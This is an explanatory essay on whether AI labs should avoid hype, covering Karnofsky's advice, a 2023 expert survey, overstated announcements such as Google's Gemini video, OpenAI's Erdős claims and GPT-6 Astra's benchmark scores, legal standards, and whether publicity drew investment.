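# Should AI labs avoid hype? Demonstrations, capability announcements and the case for restraint

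## The advice to labs to avoid hype

The companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) regularly publicize what their systems can do. Some people who worry about the dangers of AI think these companies should do less of this, because publicity draws money and competitors into the field and leaves less time to prepare for systems that could do great harm. Others reply that the public and governments can prepare only for capabilities they have seen. The disagreement is partly about facts, such as whether striking demonstrations attract investors, and partly about how to weigh more time to prepare against greater public awareness.

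People in the field use the word "labs" for companies such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes the chatbot Claude) and Google DeepMind. All three say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.

A lab can make a result public in several ways. Its researchers can publish a paper describing their method and tests. Its staff can give a demonstration, or demo, which is a staged or recorded showing of a system at work. DeepMind did this in 2016, when its program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol before an audience. A lab can also launch a product or publish scores on benchmarks, which are sets of test problems used to compare models. Often the public first hears of a new system from an executive's social media post. Each of these can serve as a capability announcement, a public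 statement by a lab that a system can do something new. A lab can announce a capability without releasing the model, which means letting people outside the lab use it, and can also release a model with hardly any publicity.

Labs have ordinary business reasons to publicize what their models can do. Training a leading model costs a great deal before it earns anything, and a visible success makes it easier to raise the money. Customers choosing between similar products look for signs of which company is ahead. Good researchers are scarce, and many like to work at labs with well-known results.

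Hype is the attention or expectation a lab creates by overstating a result or presenting it to attract notice. Disclosure means reporting what a system can do, along with the methods and limits, so that others can judge. A demo can be partly hype and partly disclosure, which makes the advice to avoid hype harder to follow than it sounds.

### Karnofsky's recommendation

Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, advised labs to avoid hype in *What AI companies can do today to help*, an essay he published on his blog Cold Takes in February 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. His default view was that "the fewer flashy demos and breakthrough papers a lab is putting out, the better."

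Karnofsky gave this advice partly because he thought the world was not ready for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and that everyone would be better off if it took longer to arrive. He hoped people would understand the main risks better over time. He also thought the work most likely to help was at a very early stage. That work was alignment research (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend), monitored standards for judging when a system is dangerous, and security strong enough to protect models from thieves. Finally, he feared that if too much money came into AI too fast, many companies would race to build transformative AI with little regard for the risks. In a footnote he put the chance that transformative AI would arrive within ten years at 10% or more, and called the possibility very scary.

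The advice covers more than boastful press releases. In *What AI companies can do today to help* (2023), Karnofsky also wanted fewer breakthrough papers, even sober and accurate ones. Some labs block their models from producing pornography or misleading images and text. He had no general objection to such filters, but wrote that, for the risks that concerned him most, the hype that comes from seeing what a system can do might be more dangerous than the direct harms. He thought that making models openly available could also add to hype and speed up the arrival of more powerful systems. He also generally did not want labs to press governments to pay more attention to AI. Sam Ward, a reader who agreed with almost all the rest, disputed that last point in a comment on the discussion forum LessWrong.

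Karnofsky also acknowledged that labs have to recruit and raise funds, so his default of avoiding hype involves "tricky tradeoffs", and a careful lab has to balance success against caution. He granted that someone might accept some acceleration to improve a particular company's chances. Some people thought it was already too late to avoid hype, but he answered that the public soon moves on to another story and that investment in AI still had a great deal of room to grow. To those who said that hype helps society understand what is coming, he replied that it gives people a skewed picture. He did not think it "clear-cut" that hype and acceleration are bad, but offered the view as his best guess.

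He asked labs to set up procedures, such as advisory boards or internal task forces, for deciding whether to publish a breakthrough or release a product that might feed hype, weighing the interests of the whole world as well as the firm's. He said he could name more than one company that had made a serious effort at each measure in the essay, but chose not to name any. Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 is a likely example of such an effort.

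Karnofsky disclosed in the essay's first footnote that his wife worked at Anthropic, had earlier worked at OpenAI, and owned equity in both. This gives him a personal stake, which could bias him in either direction. If publicity raises the value of a lab's shares, the advice runs against his household's financial interest, but if less hype means fewer new competitors, existing labs would benefit.

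### The argument in steps

Karnofsky makes his case in a few lines and leaves parts of it unsaid. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Flashy demonstrations and announcements bring money and new competitors into AI.
2. More money and more competitors speed up the development of powerful AI.
3. If powerful AI comes sooner, people have less time for the work that would make it safer.
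4. The harm from that lost time is greater than the good that publicity does by teaching the public and governments what is coming.

If all four hold, a lab should put out fewer demos and striking announcements unless it has some special reason to go ahead.

Karnofsky's essay contains no evidence that demos attract money. He describes what he expects to happen when too much money arrives, and assumes that publicity helps to bring it. One could measure that link, and also the link between investment and the speed of research. But the last premise compares months of safety research with public understanding, which have no common unit, so two people who agreed on every measurement could still disagree about the comparison.

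The size of these effects matters as much as their direction. Suppose, with invented figures, that one demo raises investment in AI by 1%, and that every extra 10% of investment brings transformative AI a month closer. The demo then brings it about three days closer, which might well be worth accepting if the demo taught legislators something useful. But if the effects simply add up, three hundred such demos would bring it about two and a half years closer. So one can accept the first three premises and still think a given demo harmless, and a lab deciding alone weighs only the effect of its own demos, while labs deciding together would weigh the combined effect.

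The argument applies to accurate announcements as well as exaggerated ones. An accurate report of a large advance may well bring in more money than an exaggerated report of a small one, so a lab could regularly act against Karnofsky's advice without ever overstating anything.

Karnofsky later cast some doubt on the premise about lost time. He joined Anthropic in early 2025 to advise it on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, and his wife is its president and one of its cofounders. In an 80,000 Hours interview that July, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he described himself as "not exactly a neutral party". He still wanted AI to move more slowly, and said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause development. But he doubted that delay in earlier years had been worth much, because people were not doing very much with the extra time.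 He thought that safety work had since become far more concrete, and that a slowdown in 2025 would be worth more than one ten years earlier.

Karnofsky also expected little from restraint by cautious people alone. He argued that too many people in AI do not want to slow down, and that if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from the labs, progress would slow only slightly, because others would take up the investment and much of the talent. He said people concerned about safety had often been the first to notice what AI systems could do, but others were probably not far behind. If so, a lab that keeps quiet about a result delays the news only until a rival finds and announces the same thing. Karnofsky did not draw this conclusion himself, as he was writing about staying out of AI development altogether. Keeping quiet would slow progress even less than that, because the lab's researchers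 would continue their work.

Karnofsky also said in the interview that a leading lab is best placed to do several good things, including informing the world by gathering and sharing evidence of how its models behave in tests and in use. This is in slight tension with what he wrote in 2023. Sharing such evidence is disclosure and need not be hype, so he has not contradicted himself, but his emphasis has shifted from what labs should keep back to what they should share.

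Karnofsky has since applied similar reasoning to a lab's safety commitments, arguing that Anthropic should drop its commitment not to move ahead where doing so would be dangerous. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic did so on the ground that, given the competition, blindly keeping the commitment would not make the world safer. Someone who reasons this way about development has less reason to expect much from one lab's silence, unless that silence keeps new competitors from entering.

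### What experts said in 2023

Two months after Karnofsky's essay, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI put a version of the advice to experts in a survey. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), they invited 92 people from labs, universities and civil society and received 51 replies, 25 of them from people at labs. Respondents, including Karnofsky, rated 50 statements about what labs should do, on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

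One statement in the survey was that labs should not release powerful models in ways "likely to create hype around AGI", for example by exaggerating what they had achieved or by presenting it so as to attract attention. Of the 51 respondents, 33.3% strongly agreed, 52.9% somewhat agreed, 11.8% were neutral, and one person (2.0%) disagreed. The mean score was 1.18, which ranked the statement 40th out of 50.

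| Labs should... | Strongly agree | Somewhat agree | Neutral or don't know | Disagree | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| assess risks before deploying a powerful model | 92.2% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 1.90 |
| not open-source powerful models unless they can show it is safe | 56.9% | 27.5% | 2.0% | 13.7% | 1.25 |
| avoid hype when releasing powerful models | 33.3% | 52.9% | 11.8% | 2.0% | 1.18 |
| notify other labs before deploying powerful models | 10.5% | 31.6% | 44.7% | 13.2% | 0.44 |

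The statement on open-sourcing (publishing a model so that anyone can run it) had nearly the same mean score as the one on hype, but opinion on it was more divided, with more than half of respondents strongly agreeing and about one in seven disagreeing. Hardly anyone disagreed with the statement on hype, and its total agreement of 86.3% was slightly above the 85.2% average for all 50 statements. However, only seven statements had a smaller share of strong agreement. Schuett and colleagues found it perhaps surprising that support was only moderate.

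The researchers did not ask respondents for their reasons, so any explanation is a guess. Some may have thought hype was minor compared with audits and risk assessments, or found the word too vague to endorse strongly. Others may have seen some use in publicity. Asked what practices the list was missing, one respondent proposed that labs show policymakers and the public what their models can do before deploying them, which is close to the opposite of having fewer demos.

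The wording also made the statement easy to agree with. "Hype" is already a term of disapproval, so few people will say they favour it. The statement combined overstatement with attention-grabbing presentation, so a respondent who objected only to exaggeration could still agree with it. It was about how labs release models and did not mention research papers. Respondents also did not have to say what funding or recruits a lab should give up to avoid hype. The survey therefore supports a mild norm against overselling but gives little support to Karnofsky's stronger advice, which also covers accurate papers.

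People at labs agreed with the norm on average, although it would restrict them. Their mean was 1.24, against 0.82 for academics and 1.36 for people in civil society. But lab respondents agreed more with almost everything. Across all 50 statements they averaged 1.54, academics 1.16 and civil society 1.36. People at labs and academics therefore both scored the hype statement about 0.3 points below their own averages, while people in civil society scored it at their average. These comparisons are weak evidence, because the academic and civil society means come from eleven people each. One academic moving from "strongly agree" to neutral would lower that group's mean by 0.18. There was also no significant difference between the groups on any single statement.

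Schuett and colleagues surveyed people chosen for their record in AGI safety and governance, and acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they already knew. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, eleven worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and none at OpenAI. Most of the 33 were researchers and policy specialists, whose views on publicity may differ from those of the executives who plan launches. In 2025 the Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, obtained two reviews of the paper, and both rated it highly (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, 2025). One of them, the anonymous *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), nevertheless warned that the sample may contain too many safety-minded people, and that agreement in the abstract is a poor guide to what labs would do.

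No later survey of experts appears to have included the question about hype. The figures show what 51 people thought between 26 April and 8 May 2023, weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4.

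## What makes an announcement hype

The survey statement on hype from Schuett and colleagues covered both overstatement and attention-grabbing presentation, but a lab can commit either fault without the other. A lab overstates a result when it leads people to believe that a system can do more than it can. It creates a spectacle when it chooses a famous opponent or a striking film to attract attention, though what it shows may be entirely true. AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol was a spectacle, but DeepMind overstated nothing by holding it. The program won four of the five games under ordinary rules while experts watched.

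Overstatement can look routine. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, it published benchmark scores, as labs usually do. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the team had "fudged" the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks, as Branford and Kraft recount in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026).

One can object to an announcement because it misleads people or because it draws money and competitors into AI. The first objection applies only to overstated announcements, but the second, which is Karnofsky's, can apply to all four combinations.

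| | Plain | Showy |
|---|---|---|
| True | A sober paper on a real advance: may speed up AI | AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol: may speed up AI |
| Overstated | Meta's Llama 4 scores: mislead, and may speed up AI | Google's Gemini video of 2023: misleads, and may speed up AI |

Making every announcement accurate could even make matters worse from Karnofsky's point of view, because people have more reason to believe a lab with a record of accuracy, and an exaggeration becomes less persuasive once somebody corrects it. Showiness matters to his argument only because showy announcements reach more people. A warning that a model is too dangerous to release can also belong anywhere in the table.

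Real announcements are harder to sort than the table suggests, because one launch usually contains several claims, and some may be true while others are not.

### Google's Gemini video

Google announced its Gemini models on 6 December 2023 and published a video of about six minutes called "Hands-on with Gemini". The video showed a pair of hands at a table while a person chatted with the model, which answered aloud almost at once. The model commented on a drawing of a duck as it took shape and recognised a game of rock, paper, scissors from a few silent gestures. Gemini seemed to be responding to live video without any instructions.

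To make the video, Google's staff had actually recorded footage, given Gemini still frames from it with written prompts, and added the spoken conversation afterwards. A spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that the company had used still images and text. Google had also described the prompts in a post on its developer blog, which most viewers probably never read. According to the post, Gemini recognised rock, paper, scissors after staff showed it pictures of all three gestures together and asked what they were doing, hinting that it was a game. In another scene, Gemini judges whether drawings of the sun and two planets are in the right order, but the written prompt had told it to consider their distance from the sun.

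Google did not concede that the video was misleading. In the video's YouTube description, the company said that it had reduced the delay and shortened the model's answers. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, wrote that all the prompts and outputs were real, though shortened, and that the video illustrated what using Gemini "could look like".

This defence is right about the answers, but the overstatement was about how Gemini arrived at them. Naming a game from three chosen pictures and a hint is much easier than following a live scene and working out which moments matter. "Could look like" also describes a possible future product, while "hands-on" normally means trying something that already exists.

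Google could have removed the overstatement and kept nearly all of the spectacle by adding a sentence on the screen explaining how it had made the film. It did something similar in May 2024 when it showed Project Astra, a prototype assistant that answers questions about what a camera sees. Google said it had filmed that demo in real time, without cuts within each part. The newer video was about as showy as the old one and much better evidence of what the system could do.

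### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of which remain unsolved. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, runs a website that lists them as solved or open. In October 2025 OpenAI staff were using GPT-5 to look for published solutions to problems that the site listed as open.

OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck accurately announced an early find, writing that GPT-5 had settled Erdős problem 339 by "realizing" that somebody had solved it 20 years before. His colleague Mark Sellke then reported that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, turned this into a claim that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts. Other OpenAI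 researchers echoed the claim, and The Decoder observed that it sounded as though GPT-5 had produced new proofs by itself.

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", Fortune (2025) reported. GPT-5 had found papers he did not know about, and "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil deleted his post, and Bubeck acknowledged that the model had found only solutions already in the literature.

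Weil may simply have misread Sellke, whose words were accurate but easy to misunderstand without knowing how Bloom used "open". If so, the case shows that a lab can overstate a result without anyone there intending to. It also shows how quickly outsiders can correct a claim when they can check it. Bloom knew the problems and could look up the papers, whereas viewers of the Gemini video had no access to the footage or the model version Google had used.

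Some critics erred in the other direction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and presented them as its own. But Bubeck had plainly described a search for existing work. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), published the following month, the researchers sent GPT-5 a link to each problem, or a screenshot, and told it to search the internet for a solution even though the website called the problem open. They saw no case in which it falsely claimed to have found a correct reference, although it sometimes overstated partial progress. Though much less exciting than ten new proofs, this helps mathematicians, who often have to guess what words an author in another field used for the same idea.

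By January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had produced new proofs of several Erdős problems, which another AI system, Aristotle, translated into a form that a computer can check. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes these problems as low-hanging fruit. Some were open but minor, and problem 397 turned out to have been a question in a 2012 Chinese team selection test.

The confusion over "open" has continued since Weil's post. In *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an AI system screened 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open, and human experts checked the output. Of the 13 problems they counted as addressed, five had solutions that seemed new and eight had solutions already in the literature. A public wiki that tracks AI work on the problems lists 24 for which people found comparable published work after an AI had produced a solution.

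By the summer of 2026, *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) listed 50 AI-assisted claims about open problems, 14 of them related to Erdős, with the caution that some might contain errors or repeat earlier work. Weil's claim was false in October 2025, but within months AI systems were doing a modest version of what he described. An overstated announcement can misinform people about the present and still be a fair guide to the near future. That does not excuse the overstatement, because readers in October could not tell which exaggerations would soon come true.

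### The two scores of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. The test places a model in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all the games.

ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model retains from one step to the next, among other things. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own method of managing context, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize published both sets of results together on launch day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

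| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,100 | about $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $40,700 | about $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | about $37,300 | about $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,100 | about $17,300 |

The harness affected Astra's score far more than the effort setting did. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to none, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

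Both scores are genuine. The lower one shows how Astra compares with other models under the same conditions, and the higher one shows what it can do with OpenAI's features switched on. OpenAI had argued for the second kind of test in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). François Chollet, a cofounder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the argument. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but thought general settings open to all of a provider's customers were fair, as long as the lab reported the settings and the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By that standard, OpenAI was entitled to publish the 99.9%.

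OpenAI's comparison with other models is harder to defend. The results table in *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Those two scores came from the Standard harness. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had changed two settings for Astra but did not give the 62.7% there. The fair comparison with Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

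Other models also do better with more helpful software. OpenAI reported 38.3% for Sol with the changed settings. That figure may come from a different set of games, since the company spoke of tripling its scores and 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%. The Next Web reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. The outlet also admitted that its launch coverage had compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the different harnesses.

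OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates" the benchmark. Its president, Greg Brockman, went further at a news conference, suggesting that people might one day say AGI had arrived around this time, perhaps with this model. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that OpenAI did not make that a formal claim in its launch materials.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize saw meaningful progress towards general ability but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize's reason was that the games are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world. In a quotation supplied for OpenAI's launch post, its president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model the foundation had tested and said it had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark. He based that judgement on the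 number of moves Astra needed, and the trade magazine R&D World notes that the figures came from a run with the adapter. OpenAI's post included Kamradt's praise but left out the foundation's caveat about AGI, although the two are consistent.

The two organisations also define AGI differently. ARC Prize means a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Success in unfamiliar games is more relevant to ARC Prize's definition than to OpenAI's. Brockman's remark was a guess about how people will later see the matter, so nobody can yet show it is false.

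A lab can also create too strong an impression by choosing which true figures to put first. OpenAI's post opens with benchmarks on which Astra scored at or near the maximum. Much further down, a table shows that Astra scored 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, compared with 60.9 for Sol and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Someone who read only the opening would not learn that Astra scored barely higher than Sol on this broader measure.

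OpenAI changed several of Astra's reported figures around the launch. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reported that a draft given to journalists had put the ARC-AGI-3 score at 98.6%. This change may be innocent, because ARC Prize's results show that Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, and OpenAI says it reports the best score at any effort. Other changes are harder to explain. Forlini found that OpenAI had cut Astra's reported hallucination rate, a measure of false output, from 4.2% to 2% and later restored the original figure. The company told her that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates.

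Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, saw the changes as "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI thought such changes were routine in the last hours before a launch. He proposed that companies say what has changed whenever they revise a published figure, which would let readers decide between the two explanations.

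### How scholars define AI hype

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that describing AI in human terms is hype insofar as it misrepresents or exaggerates what systems can do. They focus mainly on words with both a technical and an everyday meaning. When a company says that a model "reasons", the technical meaning may be only that it generates intermediate text before its answer. Many readers will take the word in its everyday sense, and the company can retreat to the technical one if challenged. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting". They judge the words by their foreseeable effects, so a company can do this without intending to deceive. Bloom's "open" misled people in a similar way, although it is not a human term and he had not used it to promote anything.

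Branford and Kraft find the exaggeration in benchmarks. A test can be presented as a measure of "reasoning" even if its makers haven't defined reasoning or shown that the questions measure it. They cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, in which more than half used a contested definition of the ability being tested or no definition, and slightly less than half had no reported justification for treating the test as a measure of that ability. They also criticise OpenAI for secretly funding FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and then using it to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train the model on the problems. A correctly calculated score can therefore still give a false impression of a model's ability.

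Both accounts allow, in principle, for accurate excitement. If hype is misrepresentation, then a true report of a great advance is not hype, however loudly a lab announces it. The report of AlphaGo's victory is clearly not hype by this standard, since "beat Lee Sedol at Go" has only one meaning and a Go match is a good test of skill at Go.

LaCroix and colleagues find even the terms "artificial intelligence" and "language model" misleading, and Branford and Kraft hold that many prominent benchmarks only mislead the public and exclude outsiders. Taken strictly, these views would condemn nearly anything a lab could announce in ordinary English, which goes too far. Bubeck used a human term when he said that GPT-5 had solved a problem by "realizing" something, but his post told readers correctly what had happened, and Weil's did not. A definition of overstatement should separate the two posts,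 and it can if it is based on what a reasonable reader would come to believe about the system's abilities.

### What US law forbids

American consumer protection law applies a similar test. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. In 2025 it did so against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text, little better than a coin toss. Workado settled, and the order bars it from making such claims without reliable evidence.

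The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors. In March 2024 the investment adviser Delphia agreed to pay $225,000 to settle SEC charges that it had falsely claimed to use clients' data in AI that helped choose investments. Delphia neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Both companies had made specific claims that an investigator could check, but much of what labs say at a launch is vaguer. Courts generally tolerate "puffery", a boast too general for a reasonable person to rely on, and a phrase such as "a new generation of intelligence" would probably qualify. They would probably treat Brockman's remark about AGI as opinion.

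A staged demonstration can be illegal. In 1965 the US Supreme Court upheld the FTC's case against Colgate-Palmolive over television commercials in which a razor seemed to shave sandpaper coated with the company's shaving cream. The "sandpaper" was actually plexiglass with sand on it. The Court held that an advertiser may not give viewers the false impression that they are watching a real test, even if the product can do what the advertiser claims. Someone could make a similar argument about the Gemini video, although Google would point to its notice on YouTube and its blog post.

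All these rules require deception, and a true but showy demo does not deceive. DeepMind misled nobody by playing Lee Sedol in public, so neither agency would have had grounds to object. Consumer and securities law also protects people who might buy a product or a share on false information, whereas Karnofsky fears a harm to everyone, caused by investors and rivals who have correctly understood an accurate announcement. To restrict such announcements, the United States would need a different kind of law, and the government would have to defend it against the constitutional protection of truthful speech.

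## Whether publicity brings in money and competitors

Karnofsky's first premise is that publicity brings money and competitors into AI. The most useful episodes for judging it are AlphaGo's matches in 2016 and 2017, OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and the releases of two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026.

Investors moved money soon after each of these events, but the timing alone doesn't show that publicity was the cause. A launch often attracts attention, shows rivals that something can be built, and gives the lab a product to sell, all in the same week. An investor who puts in money a month later may be responding to any of these. A lab that gave up showy demos but kept selling the product would still show rivals what was possible and earn the revenue. Investment in AI was also growing before most of these events, so the right comparison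 is with what would have happened without the publicity, which nobody can observe directly.

### AlphaGo and two governments

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in a match in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. The program could only play Go, and DeepMind was not selling it, so neither a product nor its revenue prompted the reactions to the match.

On the Thursday after the last game, South Korean President Park Geun-hye announced plans to invest about $860 million in AI by 2020, largely in response to Lee's defeat, according to Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*. Park said Koreans were "ironically lucky" because the "AlphaGo shock" had taught them the importance of AI in time. The science ministry also laid out an AI industry strategy, which the World Bank's *What is Korea’s Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* describes as a response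 to soaring public attention.

Officials are unlikely to have designed a programme running to 2020 in two days. They probably had proposals ready, and the match gave them a reason to announce the money sooner and perhaps to ask for more. The money also seemed unlikely to produce a rival to DeepMind quickly. Analysts cited in the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* thought that South Korean innovators were far behind and would struggle to keep pace with China and the United States. In 2021 the South Korean company Naver announced a language model on the scale of OpenAI's GPT-3, but it might well have built one without the fund.

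People more often cite AlphaGo for its effect on China. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, who once ran Google China, wrote in 2018 that more than 280 million Chinese viewers had watched the Seoul match and that AlphaGo had given China its "Sputnik moment". He meant that it had alarmed China into a national effort, as the Soviet satellite had alarmed the United States in 1957. In May 2017 AlphaGo won all three games against Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (then about $150 billion).

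Some testimony supports the Sputnik reading. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told The New York Times in July 2017 that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians.

But Chinese officials were planning support for AI before either match. In March 2015, Robin Li, head of the search company Baidu, publicly asked the state to back a national AI project. That July, the State Council listed AI among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" policy for modernising industry. In May 2016, four government bodies issued a three-year plan for AI, so soon after the Seoul match that they had probably begun drafting it earlier. The match with Ke Jie is even less likely to have prompted the July 2017 plan, because two months is very little time to prepare a national strategy. Chinese authorities had also stopped live broadcasts of the games, so the public could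 not follow them as it had those in Seoul.

AlphaGo may have helped turn AI from one item in China's internet policy into a national priority with its own plan. But the Obama administration's October 2016 reports on the future of AI gave Chinese planners another reason to act. AlphaGo most likely strengthened, and perhaps hastened, a policy that China would have adopted anyway.

### The launch of ChatGPT

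OpenAI launched ChatGPT quietly on 30 November 2022. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a link on Twitter, and anyone could sign up and use the chatbot for free. According to a press account quoted by Willison (2023), many OpenAI employees did not notice the launch. Some who noticed bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) reports that it had a million users within five days and, by some estimates, 100 million in January.

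The launch of ChatGPT did more than any other to publicise AI, but it involved hardly any hype from OpenAI. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that Altman said afterwards he had expected "one order of magnitude less of hype". People talked about ChatGPT because they had tried it, and within a day they were using it to debug code, write recipes and draft a script for the sitcom Seinfeld. A lab could follow all of Karnofsky's advice about flashy demos and still launch a product this way. OpenAI could have prevented this publicity only by not releasing the chatbot.

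Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red". Search brought in about 60% of the company's revenue, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might draw users away. Google had its own powerful chatbot, LaMDA, but had hesitated to release it for fear that misuse would damage the company's reputation. Kahn cites New York Times reports that the company now meant to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. It planned to release 20 new AI products and demonstrate a chat version of its search engine within the year.

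Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public on 21 March. In its hurry to launch, Google published promotional material in which Bard made a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope. Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the mistake became widely known.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2025 that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", NDTV reported. On a podcast in 2026 he mentioned nine months, according to The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch*, though it is unclear what date he was counting from. If he meant a few months after ChatGPT, that is roughly when Bard appeared, so OpenAI's launch made little difference to the date. If he meant nine months after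 Bard's actual launch, OpenAI's launch brought Bard forward by nine months. Pichai also has an interest in making Google look careful instead of slow, and in The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026), he attributes the wait to concerns about safety.

Business Insider (2024) recounts that Google put more resources into AI, brought its cofounders back to help with products, and merged its two AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. These were probably more important effects than Bard's launch date, because they could influence every later model.

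In January 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI announced an expanded partnership that included as much as $10 billion in new capital. The talks began before ChatGPT's launch, so its publicity did not prompt them. The Information and The Wall Street Journal reported on 20 October 2022, almost six weeks before the launch, that OpenAI was seeking new funding from Microsoft. The talks were already "advanced", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022). Fortune (2023) reported that documents sent to investors had given the end of 2022 as the target for closing the deal. Microsoft had by then invested $3 billion in OpenAI.

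ChatGPT may still have raised OpenAI's valuation. In early January 2023 OpenAI was discussing a share sale that would value it at about $29 billion, according to Fortune (2023), more than double the roughly $14 billion that Kahn gives for a 2021 share sale. SiliconANGLE cites nearly $20 billion for a sale that year, which would make the increase only about 45%. Either way, the baseline was at least a year old, and OpenAI had since released other striking systems, including the image generator DALL-E 2. The valuation under discussion in October 2022 would be a much better baseline, but reporters did not know it at the time.

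According to documents that Kahn describes, OpenAI expected to take in just under $30 million in 2022 and lose $544.5 million. At a valuation of $29 billion, investors would be paying nearly a thousand times that revenue. They were paying for growth, since OpenAI forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and more than $1 billion for 2024. Venture capital firms wanted many more shares than were on offer. Kahn noted that a cynic might connect the timing of ChatGPT's release with the fundraising, but OpenAI called the timing a coincidence.

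Stanford University's AI Index estimated that private investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. Private investment in AI as a whole fell, which suggests that investors were partly moving money from other kinds of AI. That shift still matters to Karnofsky's argument, because generative AI includes the large general-purpose models that worried him. A single deal of $10 billion would account for two-fifths of the $25.2 billion. Investors had also shown interest before ChatGPT. In September 2022, the venture firm Sequoia Capital published a report saying that generative AI could create trillions of dollars of economic value.

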